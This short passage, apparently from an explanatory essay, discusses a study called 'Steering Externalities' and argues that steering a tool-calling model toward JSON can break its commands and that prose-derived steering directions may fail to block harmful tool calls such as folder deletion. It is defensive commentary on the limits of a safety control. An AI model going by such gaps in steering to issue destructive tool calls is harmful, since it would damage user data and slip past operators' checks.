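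Tool-calling models commonly use JSON to send commands to other software, such as an email program or a database. The finding in *Steering Externalities* is therefore a warning for anyone who steers a model towards that format, although the evidence is only indirect because producing JSON is not the same as using a tool.

A direction computed from prose may also do little to prevent harmful tool calls. A command to delete a folder contains no violent or hateful language, and whether it is harmful depends on what is in the folder. An edit that barely affects prose could also break a command, because a single missing bracket can make it unusable. An operator who steers a model that makes tool calls should run its commands in a test environment, check what they do, and keep the usual permission controls on the tools.
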